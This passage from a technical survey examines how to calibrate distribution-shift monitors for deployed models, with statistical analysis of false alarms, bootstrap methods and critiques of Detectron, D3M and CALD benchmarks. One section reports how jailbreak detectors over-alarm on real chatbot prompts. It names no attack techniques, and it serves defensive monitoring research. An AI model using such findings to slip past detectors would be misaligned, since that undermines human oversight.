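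For CALD, Nguyen and colleagues define an in-distribution batch as a set of independent draws from the training distribution of inputs. By that definition, a week full of influenza patients is out-of-distribution, even if such weeks occur every winter and the pool contains the right share of them.

### Correlation within a batch

Suppose φ is the average of a score over the batch. Let σ² be the variance of the score among all patients, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two patients in the same batch. The variance of the sum of m scores consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, which makes mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

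Var(φ) = (σ²/m) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Random resampling mixes patients from different weeks, so the reference distribution has a variance of only about σ²/m. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the true variance is 3.45 times as large, and the true standard deviation is 1.86 times as large. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate should lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but it lies only 1.645/1.86 = 0.89 true standard deviations above it. If φ is roughly normal, 19% of batches exceed this threshold, even though the hospital's patients over the whole year have the same distribution as the pool. With a threshold set for a 1% rate, about 10% of batches exceed it.

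The table gives the false positive rate at a nominal 5% for other cases, leaving out the separate error from a finite pool.

| Correlation ρ | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6% | 8.9% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 19% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 25% | 36% |

Larger batches make the problem worse, because averaging removes the differences between patients but not the part of the score that all patients in the same week share. With ρ = 0.05, a batch of 50 estimates the long-run mean only as precisely as 14.5 independent patients would. The effective sample size of a batch from a single week cannot exceed 1/ρ = 20, however large the batch is.

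Medical researchers call 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect, and use it to work out how many extra patients a study needs if it recruits them in groups. *Comorbidities and characteristics of coronary heart disease patients* uses ρ = 0.05, the highest value that an earlier large study had observed among primary care clinics. 0.05 is therefore fairly high for patients who share a clinic, but patients who arrive in the same week of an epidemic could easily be more alike. A designer can estimate ρ by comparing the variance of real weekly averages with σ²/m. If the ratio is 3.45 for weeks of 50 patients, ρ is (3.45 − 1)/49 = 0.05.

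The effect is smaller for monitors that add their own random noise. D3M samples labels independently for each patient, so the patients in a batch don't share that part of the variation. If the choice of patients accounts for half the variance of φ, the false positive rate in the main example is about 14% instead of 19%.

### Measured effects of dependence

A permutation test doesn't solve this problem, because it also assumes that the individual inputs are exchangeable. In *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare pairs of 500-point samples from the same two-dimensional normal distribution, at a nominal level of 5%. The permutation test rejected 4% of the time when the points were drawn independently, but 68% of the time when both samples came from a Gibbs sampler, which generates each point from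 the previous one. Successive points had a correlation of about 0.88, so the average of 500 points was about as precise as the average of 33 independent ones.

In a second experiment on synthetic sounds, more data didn't help: the permutation test wrongly rejected 97% of the time with samples of 300 and 200, and 99.5% of the time with samples of 900 and 600.

Their remedy, the wild bootstrap, keeps the data in order. The squared discrepancy is an average of terms that each involve two observations. The wild bootstrap multiplies each term by two random numbers, one for each observation, and recalculates the average many times to get the reference distribution. The random numbers vary slowly along the series, with a correlation of about 0.95 between neighbors in these experiments. Neighboring observations therefore gain or lose weight together, which reproduces the dependence in the data. The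 method lowered the false positive rate to between 6% and 11% for the two Gibbs samples, depending on the version, and to between 11% and 15% for the sounds. But it needs a statistic of this form, which Detectron, D3M and CALD lack.

### Resampling blocks and groups

The block bootstrap works with more kinds of statistic. Kunsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, proposed drawing stretches of consecutive observations instead of single ones. Bühlmann (2002), in *Bootstraps for Time Series*, describes the procedure as listing every overlapping stretch of ℓ observations, drawing stretches at random with replacement, and joining them until the sample is long enough. Observations within a stretch keep their order and correlation.

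The simplest choice is ℓ = m, so that each calibration batch is one stretch of m consecutive inputs from the pool. Such a batch contains no duplicates, so it also avoids the distortions they cause. If a batch is much longer than the dependence lasts, the designer can build it from several shorter blocks, but they must not be too short, because inputs on either side of a join are unrelated. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, 0.64 with the one after that, and so on, and the monitor tests batches of 500. With a large pool and a nominal false positive rate of 5%, resampling single inputs gives an actual rate of about 29%. Blocks of 10 reduce it to 10%, and blocks of 50 to 6%.

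Bühlmann reports that the best block length for estimating a variance grows in proportion to the cube root of the amount of data, so with eight times as much data, the best blocks are only twice as long. The constant of proportionality depends on the data and the statistic, and there were no good diagnostic tools for checking the chosen length. Even with the best length, eight times as much data only halves the typical error of the variance estimate.

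The method assumes that the data are stationary, meaning the pattern of variation doesn't depend on the date. Most of its theory also assumes that correlations die out fairly quickly. A pool collected between May and September violates the first assumption if the monitor will also run in winter, because no arrangement of summer blocks can reproduce an influenza week. A pool of 1,000 patients from a hospital that admits 50 a week contains 951 overlapping stretches of 50, but it covers only 20 weeks, so its threshold will be only a little more reliable than one from 20 separate batches. If an epidemic makes several of those weeks correlated, the threshold will be less reliable than that.

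If the data fall into groups without a natural order, such as clinics or customers, the designer can use a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups with replacement. It assumes that the groups are independent and that future groups will come from the same population. The number of groups then matters more than the number of records. Suppose each batch comes from a single new clinic. An alarm that fires only when the batch's statistic exceeds those of all ten clinics in the reference pool has a false positive rate of 1/11, or 9.1%, whether the pool holds 1,000 patients or 100,000. If future batches will come from the same ten clinics, calibrating each clinic separately is better because permanent differences between clinics then don't raise the threshold.

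Calibration batches should also have the same structure as real ones. If a real batch contains ten patients from each of five wards, and patients are correlated only within wards, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Ignoring this would raise a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to 8.6%, compared with 19% for a batch from one ward. A hospital can reduce this inflation by mixing wards, or by testing a random 50 patients from the past month instead of the latest 50, although sampling over a month delays detection.

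Mixing matters because correlation within a batch makes a correctly set threshold less likely to detect a shift. The shift considered earlier raises the average of 50 independent scores by two of that average's standard deviations. A correct 5% threshold detects it in 64% of batches if the scores are independent, but in only about 28% if ρ = 0.05.

### Comparing like with like

Part of the variation between batches may have a known cause. In Cobb and Van Looveren's example of a wildlife camera, a batch of only daytime images should not trigger an alarm merely because the reference data also contain nighttime images, but an owl in a daytime batch should. Designers often respond to unwanted alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, which also hides the changes they want to catch.

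Instead, the designer can record a context for each input, such as the time of day, and test whether inputs differ from reference inputs with a similar context. The proposed test works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier that estimates, from the context alone, the probability that an input belongs to the deployment batch.
2. Compute a weighted discrepancy between the batch and the reference data, in which only inputs with similar contexts count heavily.
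3. Relabel inputs at random as "reference" or "deployment", using the probabilities from step 1, and recompute the discrepancy. Repeating this gives the reference distribution.

In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the range of contexts made ordinary tests "wildly uncalibrated", while this test kept its nominal error rates. A simpler method selects reference data with the same mix of contexts as the deployment batch, then runs an ordinary test. It also worked well when the context was a single number, but it failed when the context was a list of six predicted class probabilities, because matching the mix then requires estimating a six-dimensional distribution.

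The simpler method is easier to adapt to Detectron, D3M or CALD. If 80% of a batch arrived at night, the designer can draw calibration batches that are also 80% nighttime data, but each mix needs its own threshold. Neither method works for a context that is missing from the reference data, and neither detects a change that the chosen context explains. If the context is age, the monitor will not raise an alarm when the proportion of 90-year-olds triples, even if the model predicts badly for them.

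### Held-out data that never resembled normal use

Unlike in the cases so far, the pool often has the wrong long-run distribution, because developers calibrate on a clean public dataset and deploy to the public. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a language model give answers it would normally refuse. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals and one that measures how improbable the text is, each on four language models. For each of the 20 combinations, they set the threshold at the 95% quantile of the scores of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then counted alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users.

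| Detector | False positive rate on ToxicChat, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6%–27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4%–19.8% |
| GradSafe | 7.8%–30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6%–9.8% |
| Improbability of the text | 12.2%–17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a false positive rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 exceeded 5%. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak hardly changed the result. MTK had a lower false positive rate when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on an equally small set of ToxicChat prompts, so the small number of calibration prompts does not explain the high rates. MTK and the linear probe had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which helps explain why Dolly prompts got unusually low scores.

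Calibrating MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought its false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The higher threshold also missed more attacks. On Llama 2, the average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57%, so much of MTK's apparent ability to detect attacks had depended on a false positive rate nearly five times the nominal rate.

These detectors judge one prompt at a time. The same mismatch affects a batch monitor more, because averaging reduces the noise but leaves the offset. If normal users' scores are on average 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in the pool, a nominal 5% false alarm rate becomes 7.4% for single inputs, 41% for batches of 50 and 88% for batches of 200. One precaution is to run the model silently in its intended setting for a few weeks, calibrate on those inputs, and label a sample of them to check that the model works on this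 population.

### Harmless changes and correct alarms

Even with perfect calibration, a monitor may raise an alarm on a change that does no harm. Nguyen and colleagues use a short formula to explain why CALD does this. Let P and Q be the old and new distributions of inputs and labels together, and let r be the ratio of their densities, so r = 2 for a kind of case that has become twice as common. Let ℓ be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The model's error rate on Q is the average of rℓ over P, so

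accuracy on P − accuracy on Q = E_P[(r − 1) · ℓ].

Cases that the model gets right have ℓ = 0 and contribute nothing. The fall in accuracy therefore depends only on how the shift changes the frequency of the model's mistakes. (The formula assumes that no case is possible under Q but impossible under P.)

Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of emergency patients and on 5% of both surgical and maternity patients. Emergency and surgical patients each start at 30% of admissions, and maternity patients start at 40%. Each shift below moves 20% of all admissions from one group to another.

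| Shift | Emergency | Surgical | Maternity | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 40% | 9.5% |
| Maternity to emergency | 50% | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Maternity to surgical | 30% | 50% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Emergency to maternity | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6.5% |

A statistic that measured only the size of the change would not distinguish between the three shifts, though one lowers accuracy, one leaves it unchanged and one raises it. CALD has a similar weakness, and it raised alarms on several shifts that barely affected accuracy.

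Nguyen and colleagues use the formula to explain why no monitor of features alone can track harm perfectly, but the formula alone doesn't prove this. If the hospital knew the three error rates from labeled data, and they stayed the same, it could calculate the new overall error rate from the mix of patients alone. But error rates within a group can change after deployment, and the hospital can't tell from the inputs whether the model is right, as the example of the two mortality rules showed. The paper also sketches a second signal that would estimate the accuracy gap directly, but the theory behind that signal relies on an extreme shift in which the model makes the same prediction for every new input.

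Whether an alarm on a harmless shift is an error depends on what the alarm is meant to show. It is an error for a ward that has to stop using the model whenever the alarm sounds, but it is correct as a test of Q = P. The shift may also be worth knowing about, since a new laboratory code or a different patient mix can be harmless this month and harmful after the next change. Nguyen and colleagues use both descriptions. Their benchmark counts raising no alarm as correct when accuracy falls by less than about 4.8 percentage points, but they also attribute alarms on such shifts to "a real distributional difference".

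The second view is more convincing if responding to an alarm takes little effort. A hospital might respond by checking the outcomes of 100 recent patients, which would measure an accuracy of around 90% with a standard error of three percentage points. An unnecessary check takes some staff time, while withdrawing a working model could harm patients. In either case, the nominal 5% doesn't measure how often harmless changes will trigger an alarm, which depends on how often such changes occur and how large they are.

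### Recalibrating on recent data

After a harmless change, the old threshold may produce alarms every week. The usual remedy is to replace the held-out pool with recent data. In *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a threshold that changes over time can outperform any fixed one. They divide the data into segments and combine the best threshold for each, which must do at least as well as a single threshold. This proves that a good sequence of thresholds exists, but a hospital still has to find it without knowing in advance which segments contain harmful changes.

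Recalibration also changes what an alarm means. An alarm based on the original pool is evidence that inputs differ from the data on which developers tested the model, while one based on last quarter's inputs is evidence only of a change since last quarter, when the model may already have been failing.

A slow drift can escape detection indefinitely if the monitor is regularly recalibrated on recent data. Suppose the average of φ rises each week by 0.05 of its standard deviation. For the simple monitor that counts disagreements with a second classifier in batches of 50, the disagreement rate would rise from 10% to about 21% over a year. With the original reference data, the weekly chance of an alarm reaches about 83% by the end of the year. If the hospital always recalibrates on the previous 12 weeks, the reference data are on average only 6.5 weeks old. The gap between the current average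 and the reference average then stays at 0.05 × 6.5 = 0.33 standard deviations however long the drift continues, and the weekly chance of an alarm stays at about 9%. This produces about five alarms a year, compared with two or three if nothing were changing, and staff could easily attribute the extra alarms to chance.

Updating the reference distribution with only the batches that didn't trigger an alarm excludes the highest values of φ, even when nothing has changed. If a new reference distribution consists entirely of batches that passed a 5% threshold, a threshold at its 95% quantile has an actual false positive rate of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Repeating the procedure once more raises the rate to 14.3%. Adding every batch avoids this bias but lets harmful shifts into the reference data.

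The hospital can wait for outcome labels, check that the model was still accurate in the new period, and only then add all of that period's batches to the reference pool, including those that triggered alarms. It should also keep the original pool and compare recent data with it every few months. The rolling reference works well for detecting sudden changes, while the original pool can reveal drift that has built up over a year. The combined false-alarm rate of the two monitors must stay within the allowed limit. Alarms based on the original pool will also persist after a harmless change, so staff would have to record which changes they have already investigated.

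## Measured false positive and detection rates

The most direct check on a calibrated alarm is an audit on fresh in-distribution batches.

If 5 of 100 independent batches trigger an alarm, the best estimate of the false positive rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. At the lower limit, the chance of five or more alarms is 2.5%, and at the upper limit, the chance of five or fewer is also 2.5%. A monitor with a true rate of 10% would produce five or fewer alarms in about 6% of tests of 100 batches.

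| Fresh batches | Alarms | 95% interval for the true rate | Patients needed for batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1%–24.9% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6%–11.3% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 20 | 3.1%–7.6% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7%–6.5% | 50,000 |

A hospital that admits 50 patients a week would need almost two years of admissions for the audit with 100 batches. Drawing overlapping batches from a smaller set requires fewer patients but gives an imprecise estimate of the rate. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the hospital draws thousands of batches of 50 from 500 fresh patients. If φ is an average with a roughly normal distribution, the measured rate will usually fall between 1.2% and 15%, depending on which 500 patients the hospital has.

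### Detectron's results from 2022

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The first was from CIFAR-10 photographs to CIFAR-10.1 photographs. The second was to a hospital the classifier had not seen, in Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images. The third was between hospitals in a set of heart-disease records. For each shift and batch size, they drew 100 shifted batches and counted alarms at a nominal level of 5%.

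| Shift | Batch size | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| | 20 | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| | 20 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| | 20 | 57% | 88% | 51% |
| | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

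Detectron's clearest gain was on tissue images, where ten images were nearly always enough to detect the shift. On ten or twenty photographs, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance, since each rate has a standard error of about five points. On 50 heart patients, a classifier trained to tell old data from new detected 98% of shifted batches, well above the disagreement variant's rate. That classifier and Detectron both used boosted trees on the heart data, while the other methods used a small neural network, so some of Detectron's advantage there may come from the type of model.

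Each threshold came from only 100 in-distribution runs, so the true false positive rates may differ from 5% by a few points.

The photographs also provided some evidence that disagreement tracks errors. As Detectron added classifiers and removed the images on which they disagreed with the deployed model, that model's accuracy on the remaining images rose. The images removed first therefore tended to be ones the model got wrong.

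### D3M on the same three shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on these shifts with ten runs for each batch size. Each run used a new random seed to train the model, calibrate the monitor and test it on 100 shifted batches. The table gives the average detection rate and the standard deviation across runs.

| Batch size | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% ± 19 | 40% ± 10 | 89% ± 20 |
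| 20 | 25% ± 28 | 45% ± 10 | 93% ± 5 |
| 50 | 69% ± 33 | 74% ± 12 | 99% ± 2 |
| 100 | 93% ± 10 | 91% ± 11 | 100% ± 0 |
| 200 | 99% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 |

D3M detected nearly every shifted batch when batches had 200 inputs. With batches of 50 heart patients, it detected 69% on average, but the rate varied widely between runs. Sampling error from testing on 100 batches accounts for only about five percentage points of that variation, so most of it came from differences between the trained models and their calibrations. A hospital that trains one model could therefore get a monitor that detects almost all shifted batches or one that misses most of them.

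Nguyen and colleagues describe this noise as a shortcoming compared with the other methods, but the margins they print for those methods are Ginsberg and colleagues' standard errors. Those errors reflect the limited number of test batches and leave out the effect of retraining the deployed model, so they don't show whether Detectron would vary less.

The detection rates are not comparable either. The D3M preprint uses a nominal level of 10% for these benchmarks, but its figures for Detectron and six other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a level of 5%. A higher level makes detection easier. If φ is roughly normal, raising the level to 10% would increase Detectron's detection rate from 24% to about 37% on ten heart patients, compared with D3M's 38%, and from 37% to about 51% on ten photographs, compared with D3M's 40%. This adjustment is rough because D3M's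 actual false positive rate may have been below 10%.

The D3M comparison also leaves out Detectron's entropy variant, which, despite its stricter level, had a higher detection rate than D3M in eight of the nine combinations of shift and batch size. Part of the difference on heart patients could again come from the model, since D3M used a neural network there.

### Which D3M runs counted

Nguyen and colleagues kept only runs whose measured false positive rate on unused in-distribution data was below 10%, and they repeated the experiment until ten runs qualified. They do not report how many runs they discarded, so the results do not show how often calibration succeeds.

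The check can discard well-calibrated runs. If it used 100 batches, as the detection tests did, a run could raise at most nine alarms and still pass. A run with a true false positive rate of exactly 10% would pass only 45% of the time, so collecting ten passing runs would take about 22 attempts on average, even if every run had the intended rate. The check would also pass some badly calibrated runs. A run with a true rate of 12% would have a 23% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 15% would have a 6% chance.

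One reason for the filter is the temperature setting, which can make D3M flag everything. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the reference distribution, but ties can cause it without any overfitting. At a very high temperature with two classes, each sampled label differs from the model's prediction half the time. For a batch of ten, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 samples disagrees with all ten predictions, giving φ = 1, is then 99%. The threshold is also 1, so an alarm that fires at or above it goes off on 99% of batches, shifted or not. Without a check on in-distribution data, this useless monitor would appear to have a 99% detection rate.

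Their other reason is that a hospital could audit its own monitor the same way before deploying it. This makes the published detection rates relevant to monitors that have passed an audit, but the hospital has no estimate of how many attempts it should expect to need to pass one, each with new audit data.

The filter probably doesn't inflate D3M's detection rates, because runs with few false alarms tend to have high thresholds. The choice of settings is a bigger concern. For each dataset and batch size, Nguyen and colleagues searched for settings that detected the most shifted batches while keeping the false positive rate low. They therefore tuned D3M on the same kind of shift they tested it on, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

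### D3M on hospital records

The experiments with the 14-day mortality model used more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, batches of 200 and a nominal level of 5%.

In the first experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on patients admitted up to mid-2017, validated it on the second half of that year and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The share of patients who died stayed between 3.0% and 4.5%, and the model's performance hardly changed. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the comparison methods did. This is the best evidence that D3M can avoid false alarms during ordinary changes in real data, although an average over seven hospitals could hide a decline at one of them.

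The second experiment tested a much more extreme shift. The researchers trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, then replaced between 20% and 100% of the test patients with people over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew. D3M detected the shift, but so did every other method, so the experiment does little to distinguish them. Even the mildest mixture put about 40 patients over 85 into each batch of 200, so a rule that raised an alarm when several patients were older than anyone in the training data would have detected the shift.

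### CALD on fourteen datasets

For CALD, Nguyen and colleagues used a wider range of shifts, including several that did little or no damage. Seven datasets were ordinary tables, and the other seven were images or text that pretrained models converted into tables of numerical features. Each of ten runs used 50 calibration batches and 50 shifted batches of 128 rows each, at a nominal level of 5%. The accuracy changes below are for TabPFN.

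| Dataset and shift | Change in accuracy (points) | Alarms with TabPFN | Alarms with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income: men to women | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes: emergency to elective admissions | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon: new reviewers | −1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Credit Default: university to graduate school | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables: one US state to another | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank: summer to autumn 2008 | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
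| CelebA: reversed pairing of gender and hair color | −4.5 | 73% | 3% |
| CivilComments: comments that mention demographic groups | −7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17: new hospital | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds: birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1: re-collected photographs | −12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Heart disease: Cleveland to Hungary | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| PACS: photographs to art, cartoons and sketches | −27.9 | 100% | 100% |
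| Covertype: lower to higher forest | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these names also appear in the Detectron and D3M results, but the tests differ. In D3M's heart-disease experiment, for example, the Hungarian patients were the in-distribution data, while here they are the shifted data.

CALD with TabICL detected at least 99% of batches on six of the seven harmful shifts. With TabPFN, it missed most of the shifted batches on Camelyon17 and Waterbirds. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's decoder, which is about a tenth the size of TabICL's, is too small to register changes in the mix of subgroups.

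Diabetes is the clearest case of an unwanted alarm. CALD flagged nearly every batch of elective patients, even though the model was slightly more accurate on them than on emergency patients. The alarm was correct as a test of Q = P, because the two groups differ in almost every recorded feature.

The Bank alarms are harder to classify. The shift spans the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, and the model's error rate rose from 9.8% to 14.1%. Nguyen and colleagues call it benign because the fall in accuracy was below 4.8 points, a limit they calculated as

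√(ln 20 / 1,280) ≈ 0.048.

A fall in accuracy counts as harmful if it exceeds the largest fall that chance could plausibly produce in 1,280 test rows with no shift, so the limit depends on the size of the test. With 1,600 rows, the limit would be 4.3 points, and the falls on Bank and CelebA would count as harmful. A bank might well want an alarm when its model makes 44% more errors.

### A simpler monitor did about as well

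Nguyen and colleagues ran 15 other monitors under the same protocol, so this is the fairest comparison available. One averages the probability the model gives its top class. Another, GradOrth, measures how much of a row's internal features lies along the main directions of in-distribution data. The table shows alarm rates averaged across datasets.

| Monitor | Seven harmful shifts | Seven benign shifts | Benign shifts without Adult Income |
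|---|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% | 50% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% | 62% |
| Probability of the top class | 95% | 55% | 48% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 36% | 40% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 83% | 80% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD has the best balance between detecting harm and ignoring harmless changes. It does much better than the maximum mean discrepancy, which flagged almost everything. But its advantage over the top-class probability comes entirely from the Adult Income dataset.

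On that dataset, CALD's anchor loss distinguished women from men perfectly. But the loss rose, and CALD raises an alarm only when the loss is low, so it raised no alarm. The simpler monitor flagged every batch, apparently because the researchers had chosen the direction of each competing score to suit the data. In a later experiment, they used a confidence measure that raised an alarm only when confidence fell, and it raised none on Adult Income.

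That later experiment tested whether a fall in confidence could filter out CALD's unwanted alarms. It used TabPFN with the same learning rate for every dataset and included a second version of Camelyon17.

| Alarm condition | Eight harmful shifts | Seven benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 80% | 50% |
| Fall in confidence alone | 97% | 24% |
| Both together | 77% | 17% |

Requiring both signals removed most of CALD's benign alarms while barely reducing detection. But on these datasets, the fall in confidence alone did better than CALD on both measures and is much easier to compute. CALD is still not redundant, because a confidence monitor would miss a model that is confidently wrong, as Nguyen and colleagues warn.

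### CALD with fixed settings

For the main results, Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate separately for each dataset and model. They tried three rates on both in-distribution and shifted batches and kept the largest that gave a stable result, reasoning that at an unstable rate the verdict could depend on whether training stopped one step earlier or later. The false positive guarantee doesn't cover results tuned this way.

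Their descriptions of the rule also conflict. According to one, the rule ignored whether the shifted batches had the higher or lower anchor loss. According to another, it rejected a rate if the shifted batches had the higher loss for most of the final steps, which would favor settings at which CALD works. The results fit the second better, because in all four cases where the loss moved the wrong way, the rule had found no acceptable rate and defaulted to the smallest.

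Using a learning rate of 0.001 everywhere lowered the average AUROC by only 0.005, but individual results changed much more. AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.999 for TabPFN on Camelyon17 and fell from 0.996 to 0.769 for TabICL on CIFAR-10.1. The experiment with the confidence signal used this fixed rate, and there CALD on its own flagged only 37% of PACS batches, although accuracy on PACS falls by 28 points.

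Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often CALD raised an alarm at this fixed rate when nothing had shifted. They used 240 batches per condition for each of six datasets.

| Condition | Average false positive rate | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard calculation | 6.5% | 5.7%–7.2% |
| Small random differences in the processor's arithmetic | 6.5% | 5.7%–7.2% |
| New anchors for every batch | 6.4% | 5.2%–6.9% |
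| Batches correlated over time | 6.8% | 6.3%–7.5% |

All four averages are above the nominal 5% but below the guaranteed limit of 7.0%, and close to the 5.9% that CALD's threshold rule should give with 50 calibration batches. This agreement may be less impressive than it looks, because the figures are probably averages over several divisions of the batches into calibration and test sets: a rate of 5.7% is not a whole number of alarms in 240 batches. If the divisions were random, the average would be near 5.9% almost automatically.

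The false positive rate measured on correlated batches may not hold for a hospital whose patients arrive in waves. If the calibration batches are drawn at random, a correlation of 0.05 between the patients in a batch of 128 could raise the false positive rate to about 27%. The correlation in this test must have been much weaker, or the calibration batches must have had the same correlation.

The heart-disease data show why an audit is worth doing. With fixed settings and no deliberate shift, CALD's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 on nine of ten datasets, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, but 0.88 on the heart data. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in how they divided the in-distribution patients. With the real shift from Cleveland to Hungary, the AUROC at the same learning rate was 0.885. Much of CALD's apparent success on this shift may therefore come from a difference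 between two groups of patients that were both supposed to be in-distribution.

The same test included two artificial changes. Altering the proportions of the classes raised the AUROC to at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. Changing the true labels while leaving the inputs alone cut accuracy by 52 to 98 points, but on nine datasets the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. CALD does not use the labels of the batch it tests, so it was unlikely to detect this change.

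### Standard detectors under continuous monitoring

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares the false alarms of five older detectors under repeated testing. The detectors are the population stability index (PSI), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (which compares the distribution of one feature at a time), the maximum mean discrepancy, the squared difference in density, and a classifier trained to tell old data from new.

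The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the two distance measures were more reliable than the PSI on small batches, but their false alarm rates kept fluctuating as the batch size changed. Larger batches prevent most of the PSI's false alarms but don't guarantee a steady rate for the other three methods.

Monitoring many features separately adds false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 independent features at 5% each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm on an unshifted batch. The Bonferroni correction tests each feature at 0.25% instead, which lowers the overall chance to 4.9%. In the workshop study, this correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real shifts. For example, if one feature's statistic is roughly normal and a shift raises it by two standard deviations, the corrected test detects the shift in 21% of batches, compared with 64% at the uncorrected level.

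The correction is also stricter than necessary when features are correlated, as laboratory results usually are. Seldon warns that the false positive rate can then be lower than the designer's target by a factor of up to the number of features. If all 20 features always moved together, the overall rate would be 0.25% instead of 5%, and the hospital would lose detection power. A designer can avoid this by treating the most extreme of the 20 results as a single statistic and setting its threshold on in-distribution batches, which contain the same correlations between features.
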